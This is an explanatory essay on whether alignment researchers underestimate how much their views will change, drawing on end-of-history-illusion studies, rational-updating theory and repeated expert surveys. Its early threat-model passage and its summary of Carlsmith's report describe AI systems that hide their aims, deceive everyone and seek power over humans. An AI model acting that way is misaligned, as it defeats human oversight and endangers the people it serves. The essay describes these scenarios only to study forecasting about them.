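# Do alignment researchers underestimate how much their own views will change?

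## What the question asks, and the psychological finding behind it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, especially when the systems are very capable. Many alignment researchers took up the work because they think a very capable system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree a good deal about how that would happen and what would prevent it.

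A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, including the steps involved and who would take them. In one such account, training produces a system with aims of its own, which it hides until nobody can stop it. In another, the system does what its operators tell it to do, and they use it to seize a country. These threats call for different work, because checking a system for hidden aims does nothing to stop operators who want a coup, and rules about who may command a system do little if it is already deceiving everyone.

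A research agenda is a stated programme of research, with reasons for thinking it will reduce a danger. Those reasons usually depend on a threat model and a timeline, which is a person's forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work) will exist. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years has time to build a mathematical theory of rational agents from scratch, while someone who expects it in three will probably study the models that companies already sell. A change of view about dates or dangers can therefore make years of work much less useful. People also choose doctorates, employers and grants based on what they believe at the time, and if they wrongly expect those beliefs to stay the same, they will commit themselves too firmly.

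### Changing one's mind, overconfidence, and expecting too little change

Many alignment researchers have changed their minds, but that doesn't show they underestimated how much their views would change. Suppose a researcher's credence (the probability she assigns to a claim) that AGI will exist by 2035 was 20 per cent in 2020 and 60 per cent in 2026. She has changed her mind, but to tell whether she underestimated the change, we would need to know how much change she expected in 2020.

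Whether she was overconfident in 2020 is a separate question, which depends on how her probabilities compare with what happens. A person is overconfident if, for instance, only 70 per cent of the claims she calls 90 per cent likely turn out to be true. A single forecast of 20 per cent can't show whether she was overconfident, whatever happens by 2035.

Whether she underestimated how much she would change depends on what she would have said in 2020 if asked how far her number would move by 2026. She underestimated it badly if she would have said "about five points", but not if she would have said "easily forty, one way or the other", in which case her change of mind is nothing to be embarrassed about. Someone can also be overconfident without ever changing their mind, for example by remaining 99 per cent sure of something false until they die.

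The title question is whether alignment researchers' expected change is smaller than their actual change. Expected change is how far a person predicts their own credence or priorities will move by a given date, and actual change is how far they do move. Answering the question requires measuring both in the same person, and doing so for many people or many questions, because someone who correctly expects to move ten points on average will sometimes move forty.

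Most surveys of AI researchers cannot measure both expected and actual change. In a repeated cross-section, different people answer the same questions at different times. If the median forecast for AGI moves ten years closer between two such surveys, people may have changed their minds, newcomers with shorter timelines may have joined the field, or sceptics may have stopped responding. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so the average can stay the same even if everyone's views have changed. A matched panel surveys the same people again, so it measures actual change, but it measures expected change only if respondents also predicted in the first round how far their views would move.

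### The end of history illusion

Psychologists call people's apparent tendency to expect too little change in themselves the "end of history illusion". In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported having changed a lot but expected to change little from then on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which steers many of its readers towards work on risks from AI, soon passed the finding on to them in *We change more than we expect*.

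In the largest of the studies, 7,519 adults filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire to describe themselves at the time. The psychologists then randomly assigned them to fill it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They measured change as the absolute difference between the two sets of answers, so a rise and a fall of the same size counted equally. They then compared the change 18-year-olds predicted over the next decade with the change 28-year-olds reported over the previous one, and so on up to 58- and 68-year-olds, so that each comparison covered the same ten years of life.

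Predictors expected less change than reporters recalled, with a standardised regression coefficient of −0.14. The difference is reliable in a sample of this size, but it is small, and by the usual interpretation it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. The same procedure gave coefficients of −0.46 for the importance people attached to ten basic values (2,717 people) and −0.19 for preferences such as favourite music, favourite food and best friend (7,130 people). For values and preferences, the gap was narrower among older people but still present in those over 50.

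The study's best-known result comes from another 170 adults. Quoidbach and colleagues asked some of them how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average was $129. They asked the others how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week, and the average was $80. The psychologists interpreted the 61 per cent difference as people overpaying for the chance to indulge a taste that will probably have faded.

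"The End of History Illusion" offers two possible reasons why people underestimate how much they will change. The first is that people tend to think well of their own personalities and values, so they may not want to imagine losing them. The second is that imagining a specific future change is harder than remembering a past one, and people may mistake this difficulty for evidence that the change is unlikely.

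Within days, Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that nobody had measured actual change, so the predictors might have been right and the reporters might have exaggerated. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and compared their results with MIDUS, a long-running survey of American adults that had measured the personalities of 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. They computed the agreement between earlier and later personality, on a scale where 1 would mean no change. Agreement was 0.52 for actual change in the American panel, 0.51 for recalled change in their own sample, and 0.65 for predicted change. Recall therefore looked about right, while people seemed to predict too little change. But the comparison is only suggestive, because their own sample came from visitors to a French website, who answered a different questionnaire from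 the American panel.

Jarrett also thought the concert test was unfair, because people know what became of their old favourite band, including the disappointing later albums, and may have seen it play several times since.

A subtler objection, which matters more for beliefs about AI, comes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. As David Berreby reported for Big Think, Ellenberg pointed out that a person can consistently expect to change without predicting any particular change. Suppose that each of someone's five favourite things has a 40 per cent chance of being different in ten years. She should expect two of the five to change, and she can be 92 per cent sure that at least one will. But if she is asked about each one separately, her best answer is "the same" all five times. Someone asked about the past ten years doesn't have this problem, because she knows which things changed.

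A detail in the supplement to the 2013 paper fits this objection rather well. People had answered the preference questions on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and the psychologists collapsed the answers into two categories for clarity. On the original scale the coefficient was −0.06 instead of −0.19, which was still statistically significant but about two thirds smaller. To partly address the general worry, Quoidbach and colleagues had asked a separate group of 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would, and those looking ahead again gave the lower answers. That question avoids Ellenberg's problem but brings back the problem of memory.

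The objection applies fully to credences. A consistent forecaster can expect her credence to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average, so she should forecast that in two years it will be the same as today. Nobody can learn from that forecast how much change she expects. The question therefore has to be about the size of the change, or the chance of a change larger than some stated amount.

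### The dispute over life satisfaction

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, were the first to test the claim by following the same people over about a decade. They used three waves of the MIDUS survey, roughly nine years apart, and the 2,390 people who had answered all the relevant questions. In each wave, people rated their current lives from 0 to 10, then rated their lives ten years earlier and predicted their rating ten years later. Harris and Busseri could therefore compare each person's prediction in the middle wave with the same person's rating in the last.

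Average life satisfaction hardly changed across the three waves, going from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94. People in the middle wave had expected 8.20. Individually, 37.7 per cent of people were accurate about how much they would change, 35.9 per cent had expected too little change and 26.4 per cent too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change.

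In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), the original team of Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They objected that a flat average hides individual change, because some people's rises cancel out other people's falls. They compared the absolute size of predicted and experienced change across 3,909 people and found that experienced change was larger by 0.15 of a point. People clearly underestimated change from their early forties to their early seventies. The oldest participants seemed to overestimate it, though there were few of them.

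Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that they had looked at individuals, and that the real disagreement was about the direction of change. They repeated the absolute comparison on their own sample and got the same result as their critics, with an average change of 0.97 of a point against a predicted 0.82. When they kept the plus and minus signs, they found that people had expected too much improvement, by about a quarter of a point. People in their thirties to fifties were too hopeful, and those over seventy were too gloomy.

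By this stage the two sides agreed about the numbers. Most people were accurate or expected too much change, but among those who were wrong, more expected too little (35.9 per cent) than too much (26.4 per cent). The absolute measure is the more useful of the two for the question about alignment researchers, because a forecast that moves ten years in either direction disrupts a plan. The illusion still appears on that measure, but it is modest, since people foresaw about 85 per cent of the change they later reported.

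Even that may overstate the illusion, because of measurement error. A person whose satisfaction with life hasn't changed may still rate it 7 one day and 8 another, and a survey will record this as a change of one point. This noise inflates measured change but has little effect on predicted change, because people make the prediction in the same sitting as the rating they compare it with. The data would therefore show an apparent illusion even if there were none.

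*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured predicted, actual and recalled change in the same people, which the 2013 study had not done. It followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, measuring personality and values in both groups and scores on a short knowledge quiz in the second. On average, people predicted much less change than occurred (a difference of 0.72 standard deviations) and also remembered less (0.51). The difference between prediction and memory, the only one the 2013 design could detect, was just 0.18. If these figures are right, memory erred in the opposite direction from the one the critics had proposed, and the 2013 comparison made the illusion look smaller than it was.

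The pattern held on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire. Molouki and colleagues gave that questionnaire and their five-item one to another group twice, two weeks apart. Answers to the ten-item version were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.80. It is at least a little suspicious that the effect did not appear on the more reliable of the two measures.

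The study also found that people readily predicted changes for the better but not for the worse. Students whose personality scores fell by 12.25 points on a 100-point scale over the year had predicted a rise of 3.62. Those whose scores rose by 13.07 points had predicted a rise of 7.73.

### Opinions, and the memory of opinions

Political opinions are closer to beliefs about AI than personality and life satisfaction are. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) comes closest to the design the title question needs. Interviewers telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania in August and October 1996, during the presidential campaign, and reached 163 people both times. Each person rated several things from 0 to 100, including support for a welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and approval of Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. On the same scale,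 they also gave the chance that each rating would change by at least ten points in two months. This avoids Ellenberg's objection, because people can expect a rating to change without having to say where it will end up.

About half of the ratings changed by ten points or more. Depending on the topic, between 68 and 82 per cent of people had put the chance of a change that large below 50 per cent, and Lowenthal and Loewenstein counted them as predicting no change. On the environment, more than five times as many people wrongly predicted no change as wrongly predicted a change.

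The cut at 50 per cent is crude. If everybody had given a 45 per cent chance and 45 per cent had then moved, their estimates would have been accurate, but the method would have counted them all as expecting no change. The result on welfare reform doesn't depend on the cut, because 54 per cent of the people who had given a chance below 50 per cent moved. For the other topics the share was between 40 and 47 per cent, which shows an underestimate only if the chances these people gave averaged less than that. They probably did, since people could choose any chance below 50 per cent, down to zero.

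Almost none of this showed in the overall results. Approval of Clinton rose by 1.18 points across the sample, while the typical person's approval moved up or down by 11.62. The interviewers also asked each voter to name the most important problem facing the nation. Most gave a different answer in October than in August, yet the same five problems headed the list both times.

As with life satisfaction, some of the change may have been noise. Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge this but argue that the change was too orderly to be all noise, because on some topics it was related to what people had predicted, and it varied with their starting positions.

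Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, applied the 2013 method to political attitudes, asking 468 undergraduates about abortion, immigration and similar subjects. Some estimated what their views had been five years earlier, and others predicted what their views would be five years later. The results gave what they call strong suggestive evidence for the illusion in politics. This evidence is weaker than the voter study's because it relies on memory and because the students' average age was 20, so it compares, on average, the years from 15 to 20 with the years from 20 to 25. The students may well have been right to expect less change in the later period.

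People are poor at remembering their former opinions. In October 1996, between 75 and 89 per cent of the Pennsylvania voters said that their view on a given topic had not changed, but their answers had no detectable relation to whether it had. Lowenthal and Loewenstein also review earlier research on an American panel whose members gave their party allegiance in 1972 and again in 1976. About 22 per cent had switched, and 91 per cent of those who switched reported that they had not.

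The psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation in 1989. He suggested that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from what they think now and adjusting for how they believe people like them change. For recent opinions, they usually assume that little has changed. When they assume that people do change, they can remember more change than occurred. For example, many people believe that everyone becomes more conservative with age, and older people accordingly remember having been more progressive in their youth than they were. A researcher who prides herself on updating her views might likewise remember updates that never took place, although nobody seems to have tested that.

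Later work supports the general picture. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) recorded people's beliefs, had them read a text that supported or contradicted those beliefs, and then asked for their current and initial beliefs. The contradicting texts changed more people's beliefs, and people remembered their initial beliefs as closer to their new ones. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical Narratives About the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, found much the same outside the laboratory, in four studies with 10,776 people. People's memories of how much risk they had perceived and how much they had trusted institutions depended strongly on their views when asked. Small payments for accuracy did not reduce this bias, and large ones reduced it only partly.

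Forgetting past changes of view may be one reason people fail to predict future ones. In a passage that The Journalist's Resource quotes, Wolfe and Williams suggest that people who do not notice their beliefs changing may conclude that the beliefs are more fixed than they are.

### From personality and taste to expert belief

None of these people were experts answering questions in their own field, and some of the evidence may not apply to such questions at all. People could be underestimating change in personality in particular. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime in people generally. The respondents rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else on the list, but panel data from four countries showed it changing as much as life satisfaction, health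 and income, or more. If people have a mistaken belief specific to personality, their errors about it are weak evidence of how they would judge a forecast or a research programme.

A credence also differs from a taste, such as liking a band, because evidence can show it to be mistaken. A researcher who revises her timeline may have learned something, and how much revision she should expect depends on how much she expects to learn in the period. She may have more practice with probabilities than a Pennsylvania voter, and she may have read about the illusion, but this may not protect her from it. Lowenthal and Loewenstein found no relation between voters' education and the accuracy of their predictions, though the range of education in their sample of 163 voters doesn't extend very far into the levels common among researchers.

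Both causes suggested in 2013 seem to apply to beliefs at least as well as to tastes. People think their beliefs are true, which gives them a reason to expect to keep them. An argument that would change someone's mind is also especially hard to imagine, because anyone who could spell it out would already be partly persuaded. Todd Rogers and his co-authors propose that people also tend to expect other people's views to shift towards their own.

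The students' neglect of decline has no clear counterpart in AGI forecasts, because a later date is not worse than an earlier one. It might have a counterpart in how a researcher views her own agenda, where success and failure are as easy to tell apart as improvement and decline. She may easily picture the work going better than planned but struggle to picture abandoning it.

In the voter study, voters whose first ratings lay near 0 or 100 moved less than the rest, but they also underestimated their own movement the most. This is relevant to alignment research, where strong views are common. A researcher who puts some danger at 2 per cent, or at 95, is in a similar position, but percentage points measure change poorly near the ends of the scale. A move from 1 per cent to 5 is only four points, so a survey that counted moves of ten or more would record no change, although the researcher now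 thinks the danger is five times as likely.

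## How much change a consistent forecaster should expect

The studies of voters and students compared the change people expected with the change that occurred. Probability theory offers another standard, the change a person should expect given her current credences and how much she thinks she will learn. This standard helps us assess alignment researchers because a researcher who never said how much change she expected may still have stated credences that imply how much she should expect.

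The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied this standard to himself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gave rough credences to six claims about the period up to 2070. The first three were that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act on goals, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that systems with the right aims will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. The other three were that some systems with the wrong aims will seek power over humans, that this will end with humanity losing control altogether, and that this loss of control will be an existential catastrophe. Together, the credences implied about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10 per cent, and in a 2023 essay he asked whether he should have predicted the increase.

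### Today's credence as an average

A consistent forecaster's credence today equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. If that average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her credence today.

A consistent forecaster can still predict which way her credence will move. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99 per cent sure that her credence will rise to 100 per cent, and she should allow a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out, so her expected change is zero.

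Carlsmith's main example concerns a future AI model he called GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. A forecaster thinks it 80 per cent likely that the model will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Her credence in catastrophe today should therefore be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. She can consistently be 80 per cent sure that it will rise by 8 points, because the 20 per cent chance that it will fall by 32 points balances the expected rise.

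Questions with a deadline routinely produce this sort of drift. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a fixed date nine years away, with the same chance in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and expects no other evidence. If AGI hasn't arrived after one year, her estimate should fall to about 18 per cent, and she can be nearly 98 per cent sure today that this will happen. A record of steady movement in one direction is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster was slow to take in the news.

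Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, because they expect it to point to the truth. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous should expect to doubt it more over time, and if she keeps getting more worried, her probabilities may be wrong. But he gives an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat is 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 8 per cent, and she should be 80 per cent sure that it will rise to 10 per cent when no sign appears, even though she expects to survive.

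A person who thinks AGI is likely and has a small chance of being dangerous is in much the same position if she expects no good evidence about the danger until late. She can consistently expect to become more worried for a while, but only slightly. In the boat example, the expected rise is two points.

### How far a credence can grow

The averaging rule also limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise in her credence is. Suppose her credence is p, and let c be the chance that her credence will later be at least x times as large. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average of her later credences would be at least c × xp. That average has to equal p, so c can't be more than 1/x. She should give at most a 50 per cent chance to her credence doubling, and at most a 10 per cent chance to its growing tenfold. The same limit applies to the chance that her credence *ever* reaches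 that level, because the averaging rule still holds if she stops tracking her credence the first time it does.

This is a strong commitment for people with very low credences. Carlsmith takes the case of David Thorstad, a sceptic who had put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that evidence will ever raise it to 1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the doubts of someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. If her credence is 99.99 per cent, she should think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that it will ever fall to 99 per cent.

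A similar limit applies to particular pieces of evidence. If she thinks an event has probability e, seeing it happen can multiply her credence in anything else by at most 1/e. An event she was 95 per cent sure of can raise her other credences by only about a twentieth of their value. Carlsmith noticed himself breaking this rule in April 2023, when he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such a thing one day, and a friend had told him as much.

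He thinks the same thing happens with AI risk, because people give their estimates from a distance and then react differently when they see the system. Suppose that a forecaster is again 80 per cent sure that the next model will be scary smart, but puts the risk at 20 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't, which gives 18 per cent overall. Then the model arrives, it frightens her, and she says 50 per cent. Seeing something she was 80 per cent sure of could have taken her no higher than 22.5. She could also lose money by it. Before the model came out she would have agreed to sell, for $30 if it proved scary smart, a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe, since she expected to value the ticket at $20. By the time she has to hand it over she thinks it is worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

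Carlsmith found much the same flaw in his 5 per cent estimate. He had given a 65 per cent chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070. If the catastrophe requires such systems, its probability once they exist is 5 divided by 65, or just under 8 per cent. He should therefore have expected to be, on average, about 92 per cent sure that there would be no catastrophe when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. But when he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that implies.

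The doubling alone doesn't show that his first estimate was inconsistent. He should have given it a chance of at most one in two, and events with that sort of chance are common. He may also have received worrying evidence in the meantime, although news that the systems were certain to arrive could not by itself have lifted him above 8 per cent. His forecast of his own reaction is better evidence of inconsistency, because the change he expected when he thought about it was larger than his published credences allowed. He says that he may simply have been wrong in 2021, and that in such a case it is better to correct the estimate than to hold it down to stay consistent with the old one.

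### How much movement to expect

The 1/x limit only weakly constrains credences in the middle of the scale. A consistent forecaster at 50 per cent can assign a probability of up to 83 per cent to later reaching 60 per cent. The limit also doesn't measure the total movement in a person's credence if it goes up and down for years and ends near where it started.

A result in Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2021) covers both cases. The two economists measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is her credence that the answer is yes. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50 per cent, and zero when she is certain either way. They measure movement by squaring each change in her credence and adding up the squares. They prove that, for a consistent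 person, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof starts with a single step, in which her credence goes from p to q. The movement is (q − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The first minus the second is (2p − 1)(p − q). She knows p today, and by the averaging rule her expected q equals p, so this difference is zero on average. The same holds for every later step, so on average the total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty.

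Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0 and stays there, so her movement, the sum of the squared changes in her estimate, is 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 1 or 0, so her movement is 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

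A researcher who gives a claim a 20 per cent chance has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If she will eventually learn the answer for certain, her uncertainty will fall to zero, so her expected movement (the sum of her squared changes) is 0.16 however the evidence arrives. If she learns the answer all at once, she has a 20 per cent chance of going up by 80 points and an 80 per cent chance of going down by 20, and the squares of these changes average 0.16. If she always moves ten points at a time, she should expect to make 16 moves, or 1,600 if she moves one point at a time.

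Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies the same arithmetic to the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who starts at 50 per cent, moves one percentage point at a time and will know the answer in ten years should expect 2,500 moves, or four to five a week. Critics replied that evidence may not arrive so evenly. If a forecaster's only evidence is whether the catastrophe has happened yet, her estimate will shift by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, then jump to 100 per cent if one happens. Kwa and Lawrence, one of the critics, later agreed that some consistent models produce a one-point change in most weeks and others don't, although the expected total of the squared changes is the same in both cases.

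Most questions about AI risk won't be settled in the next few years, so the expected movement depends on how much the researcher expects to learn. Suppose she is at 20 per cent, which makes her current uncertainty 0.16, and she expects it to be 0.15, on average, in two years. Her expected movement is then 0.16 − 0.15, or 0.01. This is the square of 0.1, so it corresponds to a typical single move of ten points. For example, she might think it equally likely that she will be at 10 per cent or at 30.

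The formula can show whether the change a forecaster expects in her view is consistent with how much she hopes to learn. A researcher might give some line of work a 50 per cent chance of success and say that she will learn a great deal from two more years of experiments, but that she doesn't expect to move more than five points. A single move of five points would reduce her uncertainty only from 0.25 to 0.2475, which means she expects to learn almost nothing. One of her statements must be wrong, though the formula alone doesn't show which.

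### Finding too much movement, or too little

When movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty over many questions, people keep changing their minds without getting any closer to an answer. When it falls short, people become confident too easily. Augenblick and Rabin connect excess movement with overreacting to news and neglecting what one knew before it, and too little movement with underreacting and confirmation bias (giving too much weight to what one already thinks).

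When the economists applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved more than others on one question tended to do so on other questions too. On a large betting exchange, price movement roughly equalled the fall in uncertainty once the economists removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their own wages and found movement more than five times the fall in uncertainty.

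The geopolitical forecasters therefore changed their forecasts more than the new information justified, but the test doesn't measure how much change they expected. A forecaster who overreacts but thinks she is consistent will underestimate how much her forecasts will change, and the shortfall will equal the excess change caused by her overreaction.

Noise in the answers is a problem here, as in the surveys of life satisfaction. Augenblick and Rabin think it is too small to explain their 20 per cent. In their simulation, noise could explain it only if people's reported answers near the middle of the scale scattered over almost half of the scale. Brown and Chan also report that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain their result. But noise could matter more in a survey that asks about slow questions twice. If a researcher's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of five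 points, this adds 0.005 to the expected squared change between two surveys. That is half the 0.01 expected from learning in the example above.

One person's record on one question can hardly ever show that they were inconsistent. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.16 for questions that start at 20 per cent, it can exceed 3.2, twenty times the average, in at most one case in twenty. By this method, an observer would therefore need to see movement above 3.2 to be 95 per cent confident that someone was inconsistent. That would take more than 320 moves of ten points, when the expected number is 16. A refinement by Augenblick and Rabin lowers the cut-off to about 2.2, which is still almost 14 times the average.

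Showing that someone's views moved too little is even harder. In four cases out of five, the forecaster who gave AGI a 20 per cent chance within nine years will see her credence fall to zero in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. A stubborn person can therefore leave the same record as a consistent one. The test also cannot detect whether someone ignored a piece of evidence, because their credence moves exactly as it would if they had never received it.

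Pooling many questions makes inconsistency easier to detect. For 200 independent questions that start at 50 per cent and end in certainty, a consistent forecaster's total movement should average 50 and will lie between about 15 and 85 at least 95 per cent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin's main test uses a less cautious approximation, for which they suggest a total movement of at least 3. A researcher whose questions all started at 20 per cent would need about 19 settled questions to reach that on average. Carlsmith's rise from 5 per cent to a little over 10 contributes about 0.0025.

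The pattern of a researcher's changes can reveal more about whether she is consistent than their total does. Suppose she repeatedly goes from 20 per cent to 30 and back. By the 1/x limit, the chance of getting from 20 to 30 is at most two in three. On the way back, her doubt must grow from 70 to 80 per cent, which has a chance of at most seven in eight. A round trip therefore has a chance of at most 7/12, and ten round trips a chance of at most half a per cent. Yet even if she makes each move in a single jump, ten round trips add up to a movement of only 0.20, little more than the average of 0.16 for a question that starts at 20 per cent and gets a definite answer.

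These swings seem to be common among people who think about AI risk. Carlsmith writes that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems suspiciously specific to him. He relays Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that their estimate of the risk depends on which part. If so, they can learn little about AI from the swings, but they can learn how far their estimate may be from the one they would have given last week. A sensible forecast of their future estimates would include that variation.

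### Forecasts of a date

These rules apply to a credence in "AGI by 2035", but not to a forecast of the year AGI will arrive, at least not to that forecast alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for some consistent person. An expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 is very suspicious if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but may be quite ordinary if the outcome could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

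The spread of dates that a forecaster considers possible limits how far she should expect her forecast to move. Her expected squared movement equals the expected fall in the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If her standard deviation is ten years, and she thinks it will be eight in two years' time, the variance will fall from 100 to 64. Her expected squared movement is then 36, which corresponds to a typical move of six years in either direction. If someone publishes a single date and later moves it by six years, we can't tell whether she has met this standard, because she never gave the spread. The rule also applies to the mean of her distribution, which doesn't exist if she thinks AGI may never come. Credences in AGI by a stated year avoid both problems.

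### When to distrust a later self

The averaging rule assumes that the forecaster trusts her future judgment. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rationality requires this trust, a principle he called Reflection. If she learned that she would later have a credence of r in some claim, her credence in it now should be r. He supported this with a betting argument like the one about the $30 ticket, in which anyone who breaks the rule can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.

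Other philosophers soon found exceptions. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sorts them into six types. In one, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99 per cent sure you can fly by flapping your arms, which is no reason to believe it now. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will forget it. Because you have spaghetti one night in ten, you will later think there is a 10 per cent chance that you had it tonight, but that is no reason to doubt it while the plate is in front of you. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be in his right mind when he heard the sirens.

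Briggs keeps the principle only for cases where you are certain that your later evidence will be true and that you will weigh it as you now think right. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs has everyone else estimate how far their later credence will be too high or too low and subtract the error. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and you know he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he says heads, you will be certain of heads, but the chance is really 95 per cent, because he may be guessing and half of his guesses are right. You should therefore subtract five points from your later certainty.

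Briggs describes an agnostic who is considering a doctorate at a university whose professors all hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to finish it 90 per cent sure that God exists. If the university would teach her to notice evidence she had missed, she should give weight to her later view. If it would only wear her down, she should ignore that view, and if it would do some of both, she should partly correct for it. A researcher about to join a group that thinks catastrophe likely has the same problem. If she expects to put the probability of catastrophe at 60 per cent after joining, but thinks 15 points of that would come from her colleagues' social influence, she should treat the 60 as 45.

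Another case matters for anyone with a new research agenda. A scientist at a small university believes she has strong evidence for an important hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, though many people feel she should stand by the hypothesis until contrary evidence arrives. Briggs's view assumes that the scientist expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to judge it well. On those assumptions, if she thinks it 90 per cent likely that her credence will soon fall to 1 per cent, her credence today can't consistently be higher than about 11 per cent.

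The principle can still apply to a forecaster who expects to make mistakes. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by two other philosophers. Joe knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence, but thinks he is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. His errors cancel on average, so his credence today should still equal the average credence he expects to have later. The errors don't cancel in the total of his squared changes, however, and if he keeps making new mistakes and correcting them, he should expect his credence to move more than his learning alone would justify.

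Carlsmith thinks that whether to trust one's later self is a judgement call, and he mostly trusts his, because he will have far more evidence by the time AGI is near. He also thinks that some things are hard to grasp from far away, and compares himself to a journalist who has the right casualty figures but doesn't understand what a casualty is the way a soldier at the front does. His counterexample is a person with a fear of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise her estimate while she is still at home. He does not treat only the frightened versions of himself as well informed. If he one day looks at a real AGI and finds it less alarming than he had feared, he will take that as evidence too.

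## Machine-learning researchers and forecasters asked the same questions again

Most of the people in these surveys are machine-learning researchers who publish at the field's main conferences, and the rest include economists, policy researchers and people with good forecasting records. Most of them do not work on alignment. In 2023 only 7.6 per cent of the machine-learning researchers said they had thought a great deal about when machines would outperform people at everything. But these surveys are the best repeated measurements available of what informed people think about AI, and some of them surveyed the same people more than once. Alignment researchers have usually thought about these questions for longer, which may make their answers steadier, but they also follow AI news more closely and so have more to react to.

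### Three surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors of recent machine-learning papers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who suggested the waterfall example to Carlsmith, ran the surveys with colleagues. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the group wrote to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50. This time 2,778 people replied, 15 per cent of those with working addresses, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

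All three surveys asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Other respondents estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

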